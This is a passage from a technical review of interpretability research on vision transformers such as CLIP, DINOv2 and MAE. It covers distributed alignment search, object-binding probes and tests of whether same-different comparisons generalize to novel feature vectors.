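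It is hard to know which part of the state to replace. Replacing individual entries of the state vector can fail, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their example is a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the two hidden units carries a mixture of both inputs.

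In one example, the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true", but replacing the first hidden unit leaves it at "false". If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, exchange the first coordinate, and then undo the rotation, the network answers "true", because it stores the two inputs separately but in directions that don't match its units.

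### Learning which directions to exchange

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let *b* be the state of a token in the base image and *s* the state of a token in the source image, each a list of 768 numbers in CLIP. The edited state is

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ Rb + m ⊙ Rs]

Here R is a rotation matrix, m is a list of 768 zeros and ones called a mask, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. R expresses both states in new coordinates, where the edited state takes the source's value wherever the mask is 1 and keeps the base's value elsewhere. Rᵀ then reverses the rotation.

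A two-dimensional example shows what this does. Suppose color lies along the direction (1,1), the base state is (3,1) and the source state is (1,5). Each state splits into a color part and a part at right angles to it:

- **base:** (3,1) = (2,2) + (1,−1)
- **source:** (1,5) = (3,3) + (−2,2)

Exchanging only the color part gives (3,3) + (1,−1) = (4,2). This leaves (1,−1), the part where the model might keep the shape, unchanged. Replacing one entry of the vector instead would give (1,1) or (3,5). Neither has the source's color part, and both change the other part.

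DAS finds R and m by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. For each pair of images, the program makes the exchange, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the predicted answer y. Lepori and colleagues minimized

−(average of log p(y)) + 0.001 × (number of ones in m)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the predicted answer after the exchange. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which favors exchanging as few dimensions as possible. Gradient descent cannot adjust a strict choice between 0 and 1, so the mask entries start as values in between. The program pushes them toward 0 or 1 during training and rounds them for testing.

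In the original version of DAS, researchers had to choose the number of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this with a learned mask, and Lepori and colleagues allowed the mask to include any dimensions instead of one continuous block. They ran a separate search for shape and for color at every layer, which took about 250 GPU-hours per model.

A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable parameters, and each search used about 2,000 pairs of images. Success on the training pairs would therefore be very weak evidence that shape and color are stored separately. The relevant scores come from pairs built from test images.

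### Image pairs that rule out copying the verdict

By the later layers, an object's tokens may contain the model's same-or-different judgment of the whole image. If the source image had the answer that the intervention is supposed to produce, DAS could score well by finding the direction that carries this judgment and copying it, without changing any color.

In the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues gave the base and source images the same label, so that copying the source's label could not change the answer. To test color, they started with a base image of two objects that differed only in color, such as a red triangle and a blue triangle, and chose a source image that was also labeled "different" and contained a blue object. Replacing the red triangle's color with that blue should change the answer to "same", while copying the source's label would leave it at "different". To change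 the answer from "same" to "different", they started with two matching objects and took the color from a source image with two matching objects of another color.

Changing the answer from "different" to "same" is harder than the reverse. The new color has to match the other object's color and the shape has to stay intact, whereas almost any damage to one object will turn "same" into "different". A subspace that only scrambled the object would therefore score about 50%. An exchange with no effect would score close to 0%, well below chance, because the predicted answer is always the opposite of the original one.

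The test is less strict if the blue object in the source image is also a triangle, because exchanging the whole object would then work as well as exchanging only its color. The published description gives the source object's color but not its shape. The sparsity penalty discourages exchanging the whole object but doesn't prevent it.

### Why the researchers shuffled the patches

In ViT-B/32, the exchange involves one token from each image. In ViT-B/16, each object has four tokens, and the same rotation and mask apply to all four. During training, Lepori and colleagues randomly shuffled the four source tokens, so the token for the top right of the base object might receive its new values from the bottom left of the source object. During testing, they matched the tokens by position.

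Without shuffling, the search could succeed by exchanging local details. For a triangle, one token might contain only a slanted edge and another only a corner, and moving all four pieces to the corresponding places would move the shape. With shuffling, the search can succeed only if each token carries information about the whole object's shape in a form that works in any of the four places.

Shuffling makes the test much harder for shape than for color. Each patch of a red triangle contains some red pixels, so a token can represent the color from its own patch alone. It can represent the overall shape only if attention brings in information from other patches. Success on shape is therefore better evidence than success on color that the perceptual stage has combined the patches into a representation of an object.

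Isolating color also takes some processing, because in the raw image an object's shape determines which pixels have its color. Changing a large red square to blue, for example, changes more pixels than changing a thin red star to blue. The same exchange can work for both only after the model has separated color from shape.

### What the exchanges showed

Lepori and colleagues could exchange shape and color separately in CLIP's early layers, on both the discrimination task and RMTS. From layer 5 onward, interventions on the object tokens succeeded no more often than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, with highly separated shape and color. The separation was weaker in the ImageNet model, DINO, MAE and the model trained from scratch.

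CLIP's object tokens may still contain shape and color despite the drop at layer 5. An edit changes the answer only if later layers still use the edited information from those tokens. If the other object's tokens have already received the color information, editing the original copy won't change the answer. This fits the idea that the model builds its object representations first and then compares them.

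The timing fits less well. Attention to the other object doesn't peak until layer 6 in the discrimination task, so one might expect edits at layer 5 to still work. Perhaps enough information has already moved by layer 5, or the tokens may still hold the properties in a form that a linear exchange can't capture. The intervention scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues took the replacement from the wrong object in the source image. In the example above, this object isn't blue, so its color should not make the two triangles match. If the exchange had succeeded by moving information spread over the whole image, the wrong object might have worked just as well. In CLIP, the control didn't score above chance.

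The control could still turn "same" into "different", because both objects in those source images have the new color. It fails only at turning "different" into "same", so it would reach about 50% even if the color subspace were perfectly specific. Importantly, it did no better than that.

### Why RMTS scores can stay near 50%

In RMTS, the scores level off around 50% in the deeper layers, possibly because of how the image pairs are built. To build each image pair, Lepori and colleagues choose one pair of objects to intervene on and pick a source object from the other pair. They then change the source object's shape or color in a copy of the image and use that copy as the source image.

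Suppose the base image shows two red triangles and two green stars. Both pairs match, so the answer is "same". The source image is identical except that one triangle is blue, so the answer is "different". If we transfer the blue to one of the stars in the base image, the stars no longer match, and the predicted answer is also "different". DAS could therefore succeed by copying the source image's answer.

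This shortcut is available whenever the source object comes from a matching pair. Both pairs match in a quarter of the images. Only one pair matches in half of the images, and the source object comes from that pair half the time. The shortcut is therefore available in 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 of the images. In the other half, copying the verdict gives the wrong answer.

An intervention that only copies verdicts would therefore score 50%, so a score near 50% in a deep layer is not evidence that shape and color are still separable there. An intervention with no effect would score near zero.

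### Can an exchange create the pathway it finds?

DAS looks for any exchange that produces the predicted answer, so it might find one that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that returns its input *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, respectively.

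The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, exchanging the component along (1,1,0), a direction that excludes the third unit, changes the hidden state from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had exchanged the third unit. The intervention used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

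Makelov and colleagues report the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction that represents the order of the two names, first in the hidden layer of an MLP, which processes each token separately, and then in the residual stream.

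| Effect on the preference for the right name | Hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange along the direction that DAS found | −46.7% | −140.7% |
| Same, without the part judged disconnected | −13.5% | −127.5% |
| Exchange of the whole state | +8% | −123.6% |

A reduction of more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher than the correct one on average. In the hidden layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that later computation cannot read. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference.

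The architecture helps explain this. The hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions but passes on only 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that leaves all later components unaffected. Everything earlier layers contribute to a token also passes through that token's residual stream, so the signal can't bypass the intervention there.

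Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, dispute the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for illusions also rejects faithful directions. Everyone agrees that the direction of the third unit carries the signal in the three-unit network. Yet when Wu, Geiger and colleagues remove the disconnected part from this direction, the rest moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

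This calculation works only if we leave the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as an exchange along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test doesn't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units can swap the directions' roles.

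The dispute over the experiments matters more for vision transformers. Wu and colleagues point out that the hidden-layer exchange changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream. They conclude that DAS had found nothing in the hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far the exchange shifts the model toward another answer, since several components may contribute to a signal even if none of them can change the answer alone.

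Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, which tried to change facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each direction was learned from and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it might only return the source's answer.

Lepori and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They intervened on the residual stream, counted changed answers on test images, and used source images with the same label in the discrimination task. The illusion objection is therefore much weaker here than for hidden layers. It still applies to some extent, because the residual stream is a bottleneck only for its own token, and information about an object can also travel through other tokens.

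### Alignments flexible enough to fit any network

A broader objection is that the search allows only rotations, although the formal definition of implementing a procedure doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if other transformations are allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any procedure for solving it. The proof relies on a few assumptions, mainly that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output.

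Roughly, if the hidden state still identifies the input, a flexible enough function can compute the procedure's answer and insert a state that produces it. The reasoning we wanted to find in the network then takes place in the function.

Experiments suggest that the problem extends to networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used flexible nonlinear functions to align a simple procedure with language models on a version of the Mary and John task, and the alignment reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They could also align the procedure with small trained models that had never learned the task. On a four-object equality task with the same logical form as RMTS, the alignment was more than 80% accurate for a small network with random weights.

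Linear alignments were more informative than nonlinear ones. On the equality task, the accuracy of linear alignments fell sharply in the last of the three layers, while that of nonlinear alignments was almost perfect in all three. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. But it was sometimes higher, so the linear alignment may have learned part of the task itself.

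Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen a related effect in networks with random weights. DAS scored no better than chance when the hidden layer was small. Its score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because DAS had more random structure to search.

Lepori and colleagues used only rotations, so the theorem about unrestricted alignments doesn't apply to their work. The milder worry about a large linear search still applies, and the comparison between models is the best evidence against it. The search had the same freedom in MAE as in CLIP, and MAE also does well on discrimination, yet its shape and color were less separable. If the rotation alone could create the separation, it should have done so in MAE too.

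It would also help to run the search on a vision transformer with random weights, and to learn the color subspace from, say, twelve colors and test it on the remaining four. Sutter and colleagues found that a nonlinear alignment failed on names absent from its training set. Lepori and colleagues tested on new images, but with the same 16 shapes and 16 colors. They did insert novel vectors into the subspaces to study the comparison itself.

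Because the search covers only linear subspaces, it can also miss variables that a model stores nonlinearly. A low score for DINO or MAE might therefore mean that the model mixes shape and color, or that it separates them nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks had done so. It is unclear how well this applies to vision transformers.

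### What a successful exchange leaves open

Even a perfect score wouldn't identify a unique place where the model stores color. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and the same procedure can be aligned in several valid ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions is not enough to establish where the network represents each variable. It is therefore safer to conclude that CLIP has a subspace through which we can change color than that DAS has found *the* color subspace. Repeating the search from different starting points and comparing the subspaces would show how stable the result is.

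A subspace may also represent something simpler than its label suggests. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Using DAS, they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that only identified the two words.

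They got a different result for a network trained on the four-object equality task. DAS matched it perfectly to a procedure that checks whether each pair matches, while their best alignment with individual units scored 73%. They could not break its representation of "the first pair matches" down into the identity of the first object, so this network seemed to represent the relation itself.

CLIP's "shape" subspace might likewise combine several simpler features, such as the number of corners and the curvature of the outline. Shape could still be separate from color in that case, but a successful exchange wouldn't show that the model has a single variable for shape.

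### Edited states outside the model's normal range

Interchange interventions depend on the edited state resembling one that the model could produce by itself. If it doesn't, the later layers' response may reveal little about normal processing. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often fail to meet this condition. Alexa Tartaglini, who co-led the same-different study, is one of the paper's four authors.

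They start with a geometric example. Suppose all of a network's normal states for some class lie inside a circle of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from a state at (r,0) and the second from a state at (0,r), we get (r,r), which is about 1.4r from the center and so outside the circle. They prove that some exchanges leave the normal region unless it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measure the effect for three methods, including a version of DAS on a language model with seven billion parameters. In each case, the edited states differ from normal states more than normal states differ from each other.

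Such a mismatch can be harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, but it can also be misleading. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the average difference between two classes changes one input's class, but only by activating a unit that is inactive for every normal input. When they moved the edited state back into the range of normal states, the class no longer changed. In another example, an edit looks harmless in some contexts but changes the answer in others.

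To reduce the mismatch, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS objective that pulls each edited state toward the average of normal states with the intended values. On the language model, a small amount of this correction brought the states closer to normal without lowering intervention accuracy. On artificial data, training with only a modified version of the correction cut the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99% under both methods. The corrected alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. They caution that a smaller mismatch lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

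This objection applies to a linear search on the residual stream. Lepori and colleagues did not report how far their edited states were from normal ones, and a high intervention score can't show that they were close, since DAS can score well with unusual states.

Their images make this easy to check, because a researcher can compare each edited state with the states that real objects of that shape and color produce at the same layer. The comparison would also further test whether shape and color are separate. If they are fully independent, every color value can occur with every shape value, so swapping the color should turn one normal state into another. A large mismatch in the directions later layers use would suggest the two properties still depend on each other, even where the model gives the predicted answer.

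## Checking whether patches are grouped into objects in natural photographs

The models barely had to group patches into objects in the patch-aligned images that Lepori and colleagues used. In a photograph of two overlapping deer, a model must identify which patches belong to which deer before it can compare them. If it can't, we may learn little about ordinary vision from a perceptual stage found in the synthetic images.

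Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained models represent this grouping. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a probe that takes the token vectors of two patches from the same layer and predicts whether the patches belong to the same object.

### A probe for pairs of patches

Call the two vectors x and y. Li and colleagues compared several probes, including these two:

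- **linear:** p = σ(w·x + w·y + b)
- **quadratic:** p = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here p is the predicted probability that the patches share an object, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the vector w, the matrix W and the number b. W is symmetric, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, which can't work in general. Suppose each patch of a cup scores u and each patch of a plate scores v. The probe accepts cup-cup and plate-plate pairs only if 2u and 2v are both above its threshold. But then their average, u + v, is also above the threshold, so the probe wrongly accepts cup-plate pairs.

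The quadratic probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other. If cup patches have the value +1 along some direction and plate patches have −1, the product is +1 for two patches of the same object and −1 otherwise. Attention heads also compare tokens by using a learned matrix to multiply their vectors together, so a later head could in principle use the same information directly.

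Li and colleagues also tried classifying each patch in a pair separately, for example as "car" or "road", and then comparing the two classifications. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward, the quadratic probe beat both this method and the linear probe. The model therefore represents some information about which patches belong together, beyond the kind of object each one shows.

### How well the models group patches

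The photographs came from ADE20K, where annotators outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table gives each model's best layer, with depth scaled from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
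| ImageNet labels (large) | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP (large) | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE (large) | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

The comparison isn't perfectly even because DINOv2 received whole images 518 pixels wide, while CLIP received crops 224 pixels wide that showed less of the scene. Apart from DINOv2-Base, these models are larger than the ones in the same-different experiments.

MAE's low score is the most disputed result. It is slightly below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got from a single threshold on the distance between patch embeddings. But in *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of quadratic probe on images of two identical colored blobs, and the base-size MAE scored highest of seven models, at 99.0%. DINOv2 reached 98.7% and the CLIP B/16 model 91.3%, against a baseline of about 50%.

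MAE also does reasonably well on some photographs. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) placed two dots on each photograph and trained a small network to judge from the model's final patch vectors whether both dots lay on the same object. MAE scored 80.7%, compared with 89.0% for DINOv2 and 71% to 72% for transformers trained on category labels. In *Objects as Addresses*, MAE's best attention head separated objects of the same category about as well as DINOv3's.

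MAE's grouping therefore seems to depend heavily on the images, the layer and how researchers read it out. It would be a mistake to attribute MAE's lack of clear stages in the same-different task to an inability to group patches.

### How edges help to join patches

Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for a mechanism by rotating or shuffling the patches of each blob, which keeps the contents of the patches but breaks the outline. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model, but stayed above 80%. The models seem to use continuous outlines along with other cues, such as which patches are close together.

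They then slid one edge patch past its neighbors and measured how much the neighbors attended to it. Some heads attended to the patch much more when it completed the outline than when it was rotated. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and a head's score on blobs tended to predict its score on photographed objects.

Disabling the five heads with the highest scores often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. Disabling these heads was usually also more selective than disabling random heads in at least one layer of each model. Tartaglini and Lepori call these results positive but somewhat preliminary, because the random sets may have included other heads that track outlines.

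### Does anything depend on the grouping signal?

Li and colleagues tested whether other tasks depend on this information. They used the quadratic probe to split each token's vector into a "binding" part, which indicates which patches belong together, and a remainder for the patch's other features. In layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled the binding parts among the patches of each image and retrained a simple classifier to outline the objects.

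Shuffling the binding parts lowered the score for instance segmentation, which requires a separate outline for each object, from 35.14 to 28.19. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 100 is a perfect match. Shuffling only half of the binding parts lowered it to 31.39. For semantic segmentation, which only requires the right category for each region, shuffling lowered the score from 44.14 to 39.20. The relative drop was 20% for instance segmentation and 11% for semantic segmentation, as we would expect if the binding parts help to separate individual objects.

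Shuffling also raised the loss on DINO's pretraining objective from 0.618 to 0.675. Li and colleagues then tried the opposite, replacing the binding part of each patch with the average across its object, and the instance segmentation score rose to 37.02. But the averaging relied on the true object outlines, so it gave the classifier some of the information it was supposed to predict.

Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between grouping and performance on other tasks. They assume the probe splits each vector cleanly, and they tested only one outside task, segmentation. The shuffled part may contain other useful information, such as texture or position. Shuffling a random part of the same size would show how much of the damage is specific to grouping.

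### Two identical red cars

A same-different judgment makes an unusual demand on grouping. The model has to represent two identical objects as separate so it can compare them, while also representing them as alike.

Li and colleagues tested this on an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make, and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches that looked similar, such as the red surfaces of the cars and the boat. In the middle layers, it mostly linked patches of the same individual object. In later layers, it increasingly linked patches across all three red cars.

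A simpler image of two identical cars and a boat gave a similar result. Before layer 12, the probe correctly scored pairs of patches from different cars close to 0. By the last layer, many of these pairs scored close to 1.

The loss of position information may explain this. Two patches with identical pixels start with vectors that differ only in their position codes. Without that difference, every attention layer would process the patches identically, so the model needs position to tell identical cars apart. Li and colleagues found that a patch's coordinates became harder to recover around layer 21 of 24, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

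If a same-different model followed the same order, the middle layers would be the best place to compare objects. Comparing them only after the model had grouped them by class would be risky, because two red cars of different makes should count as "different". In the fine-tuned CLIP model, attention between the objects peaks about halfway through the network, which would be early enough. But the car example used only a few images and a different model, which had no same-different training.

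*Objects as Addresses* suggests that late layers don't lose the distinction entirely. Its experiment used images of two identical copies of a zebra pasted onto a background, with three zebras and three backgrounds. In one head in layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2, patches of the two copies attended to different places in all nine combinations. When one copy moved, the average position its patches attended to moved by 4.68 patches, while that of the other copy moved by only 0.98.

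So a probe on the token vectors can miss a distinction that a particular attention head makes. These heads could also meet both demands, because they attend to different places for each zebra but pass on similar information about both. No one has shown that a same-different model uses them this way.

### Large objects and objects of the same class

A probe with an average accuracy of 90% can still fail systematically on some pairs. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) used the quadratic probe on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large to find out which pairs it gets wrong.

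For two patches of the same object, accuracy fell from 97.5% on objects covering two to four patches to 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more. This is mostly an effect of distance, since large objects contain patches that are far apart. When Singal compared pairs at the same distance, objects of different sizes gave similar results. The probability that the probe links two patches of one object roughly follows

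P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches at long distances. On COCO, another collection of photographs, DINOv3's probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with λ about 5.5. CLIP showed a similar decline. Singal warns that the exact value of λ depends on the probe and on how one groups the distances.

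The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, which Singal takes as evidence that it comes from the models' representations. But some of it may come from the training pairs. Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so any probe trained on ordinary photographs can learn to classify them that way. In *Objects as Addresses*, proximity alone separated same-object from different-object pairs with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, even when both objects belonged to the same category. Training the probes on same-object and different-object pairs matched for distance would show how much of the decline remains.

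A system that represents objects can still show a distance effect, as people do. Adeli and colleagues gave their two-dot task to 72 students, who were right about 90% of the time. When both dots were on the same object, the students took longer to answer if the dots were farther apart.

Singal's other main result is that the probe separates two objects of the same class less reliably than two objects of different classes. The gap is 13.5 points for DINOv2 and 12.5 for DINOv3, and it stayed between 12 and 14 points after Singal matched for distance or size. It is about twice the gap found by measuring how similar the two vectors are. Occlusion made almost no difference once Singal matched objects for size.

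The synthetic same-different objects cover one or four patches, the sizes at which grouping is easiest. Same-different questions about photographs often involve pairs like two large chairs side by side, which would be much harder to group because each chair's patches are far apart and both objects have the same class.

### How this bears on the perceptual stage

These results make a perceptual stage more plausible outside synthetic images. Several pretrained models represent which patches belong together without being trained to do so. In the CLIP B/16 model, the heads that follow outlines are mostly before layer 4, and the blob probe's accuracy peaks at about the same depth. This fits well with the same-different experiments, where attention within objects peaks at layer 3.

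The timing is less consistent for DINOv2. Its attention within objects also peaks early in the same-different experiments, but on photographs the grouping probe works best about four fifths of the way through the base-size model. Grouping patches into objects may take more layers in a cluttered scene, in which case perception and comparison might overlap.

The perceptual stage has to do more than group patches. It also has to represent which features belong together, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat as a separate problem in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colors and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, so the model has to attach each color to the right shape. In synthetic images with 18 objects, a probe on DINOv2-Large's final patch tokens recovered 92% of the information about which combinations were present.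 The best probe on the classification token alone recovered less than half. As with any probe, the model may not use the information recovered. Lepori and colleagues also exchanged shape and color in the patch tokens, although they succeeded in early layers.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal tested same-different judgments, and good grouping doesn't guarantee that those judgments will be accurate. DINOv2 had the highest grouping accuracy in Li and colleagues' comparison, but after fine-tuning it performed at chance on the photorealistic same-different scenes, while CLIP did well. One could run the grouping probe on both fine-tuned models as they judge those scenes. If DINOv2 groups the patches correctly even when its answer is wrong, the error must come from how it represents the objects' features or how it compares them.

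## Testing whether the comparison depends on the objects compared

Because CLIP's early layers represent shape and color separately, researchers can replace either one with a value that no real object has. Lepori and colleagues did this to study the relational stage. If the later layers compare whatever vectors they receive, the model should answer "same" when both objects have the same invented color. If the layers rely on a learned list of matching colors, the model should answer "different", because the invented color won't be on the list.

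### Three meanings of object-independence

A comparison can be independent of the objects compared in a weaker or a stronger sense:

- **New pairs:** it works for pairs that were absent from training, as long as each shape and color was present.
- **New values:** it also works for shapes and colors that were absent from training but resemble or blend the familiar ones.
- **Arbitrary vectors:** it works for any two vectors, much as a computer program can check whether two strings match without knowing what they mean.

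Ordinary test images already provide some evidence about new pairs. The 256 objects form 32,640 non-matching pairs, but the training set contains only 3,200 "different" images, so it covers at most a tenth of these pairs. CLIP's 99.3% test accuracy therefore means that it correctly judges many pairs absent from the training set. But this test is undemanding, because a program with separate lists of matching shapes and matching colors would also pass it.

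The exchanges of shape and color have the same limitation. They move a familiar color from one object to another, so the later layers only have to compare familiar colors.

### Inserting colors that no object has

To test unfamiliar values, Lepori and colleagues again used the shape and color subspaces that distributed alignment search had found, this time replacing the contents for both objects at once. If an image shows a red triangle and a blue triangle, the correct answer is "different", and inserting the same invented color into both should change the answer to "same". If the two triangles match, inserting a different invented color into each should change the answer from "same" to "different".

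They first saved the contents of the subspaces for a set of validation images, then created new vectors in four ways. Suppose, for example, that the color subspace has only two dimensions, with red at (4,1) and blue at (2,5).

- **Sums** add the vectors of two randomly chosen objects, so red and blue give (6,6).
- **Averages** take the midpoint, (3,3).
- **Per-dimension samples** draw each number separately from a bell curve fitted to the values that real objects have in that dimension.
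- **Random noise** draws each number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever values the model normally uses.

In the CLIP model trained on discrimination, inserting sums worked best, averages worked partly, samples rarely worked, and random noise never worked. The insertions worked best at layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage.

A list of 16 matching colors can't easily explain the results with sums and averages. A model using such a list should judge two copies of a red-blue blend "different", because the blend matches no entry. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison is somewhat abstract because it doesn't depend on memorized objects, though it cannot handle completely arbitrary vectors.

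DINOv2 showed the same pattern, and the other models gave largely similar results. The test therefore doesn't distinguish CLIP from MAE, even though only CLIP shows clear stages in its attention. The result is also harder to interpret for MAE, where the subspaces the search found were less separate.

As with the exchanges, an insertion that always makes the model answer "different" would score 50% if both kinds of trial are equally common, so an overall score can hide a large gap between the scores for each kind.

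### Why sums might work better than averages

The sum of two vectors is exactly twice their average, so the two have the same direction and differ only in length. Because of that difference, averages lie between familiar colors while sums usually lie farther out than any real color, which makes averages seem like the easier case.

The extra length could help in the trials where the answer should become "different". If the vectors are chosen independently, two averages are typically about 71% as far apart as two real colors, while two sums are about 141% as far apart. Comparing these images requires some tolerance for noise, so the model would more often classify two averages as the same color than two sums. In the trials where the answer should become "same", both objects receive identical vectors, so the distance between them is zero either way. Scoring the two kinds of trial separately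 would show whether this explains the advantage of sums.

It would also show how to describe the range over which the comparison works. That range seems to extend beyond the familiar colors, since the comparison succeeds on sums that lie outside them. It may be better described as the vectors built from familiar ones.

The model could also pass the test with a comparison that works only for the original 16 colors. A vector inserted at layer 2 or 3 passes through further layers before attention between the objects peaks, and those layers might pull a blend toward the nearest familiar color. Two copies of the blend would then usually become the same familiar color, and two different blends would usually become different ones.

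*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus" in language models, where a small change to a normal internal state has little effect on later layers. The plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. Sums of colors are not small changes, so the same thing may not happen here. Measuring the edited color again at layer 4 or 5 would show whether it is still a blend.

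### What the failure on noise means

The random noise may have disrupted the later layers so badly that they could not compare anything, so the failure on noise does not show that the comparison needs known colors.

The scale of the noise is one reason to suspect this. A vision transformer rescales each token's vector before passing it to the attention heads. If the inserted noise vector is much longer than a normal color vector, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the token, including shape information. If it is much shorter, the color nearly disappears, and later layers may have trouble distinguishing two different noise vectors. Errors caused by either problem would reveal little about how the model compares colors.

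A better control would change only the vector's direction and keep its length fixed, as the study of activation plateaus does by rotating the state toward a new direction. For the same-different models, researchers could rescale the noise to the length of an ordinary color vector before inserting it.

Per-dimension samples mostly avoid the scale problem, because each number comes from the normal range for its dimension. But they ignore how the dimensions vary together. Suppose real colors always lie near the line from (4,1) to (1,4), so that one number is high when the other is low. Sampling the numbers separately can give (4,4) or (1,1), which no mixture of the real colors would produce. Sums and averages preserve more of these relationships. Averages and samples therefore differ in more than how new the colors are.

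Noise produces an unnatural state, but that alone can't explain the result either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to a language model's internal state almost surely gives a state that no prompt could produce. The same holds for steering vectors extracted from the model's own states, which often change behavior as intended. Most edits are therefore unnatural by this standard, so an explanation has to consider how far the state moves and whether later layers respond to the change in an unusual way.

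The conditions also differ in how the new vectors enter an object's four tokens in ViT-B/16. For sums and averages, Lepori and colleagues combined the two source objects patch by patch, so the top right token received a blend of the two objects' top right tokens. For samples and noise, they inserted one vector into all four tokens. This removes any normal differences between the tokens in that subspace, so samples might do worse partly for this reason.

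This difference disappears in ViT-B/32, which has one token per object. Lepori and colleagues report broadly similar results for CLIP B/32, which suggests that repeating the vector is not the main reason samples and noise fail. One could test this directly in B/16 by repeating a single sum across the four tokens or by drawing four separate samples.

Even so, the failure on noise counts against the idea that the model directly subtracts one color vector from the other, since two identical noise vectors would cancel and the answer would be "same". Attention heads, however, multiply tokens together through a learned matrix. Training shapes this matrix along the directions where real colors vary, but may do little to constrain it along other directions. Such a comparison could handle any blend of familiar colors and still fail on noise, even if the noise disrupted nothing else in the model.

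The most informative experiment would test the model on combinations of the 16 familiar colors with new random weights, and on noise vectors of the same length that lie outside the colors' span. If the model succeeded on the combinations but failed on the noise, that would suggest it has learned to compare along certain directions rather than at a fixed list of points along them.

### Can a trained network compare arbitrary vectors?

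A neural network can learn a comparison that works for new vectors. Tong and Pehlevan showed this with small networks, which they trained on pairs from a fixed collection of random vectors and tested only on vectors outside that collection.

A short formula captures their hand-built solution. Let s and s′ be the sums of the entries in the two input vectors. The network computes

f = |s + s′| − ρ|s − s′|

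and answers "same" if f is positive. The number ρ sets how heavily differences count. With ρ = 10, inputs with sums 3 and 3 give f = 6, so the answer is "same". Sums of 3 and 5 give 8 − 20 = −12, so the answer is "different". For random non-matching inputs, the probability of a correct answer is (2/π) × arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and about 94% for ρ = 10.

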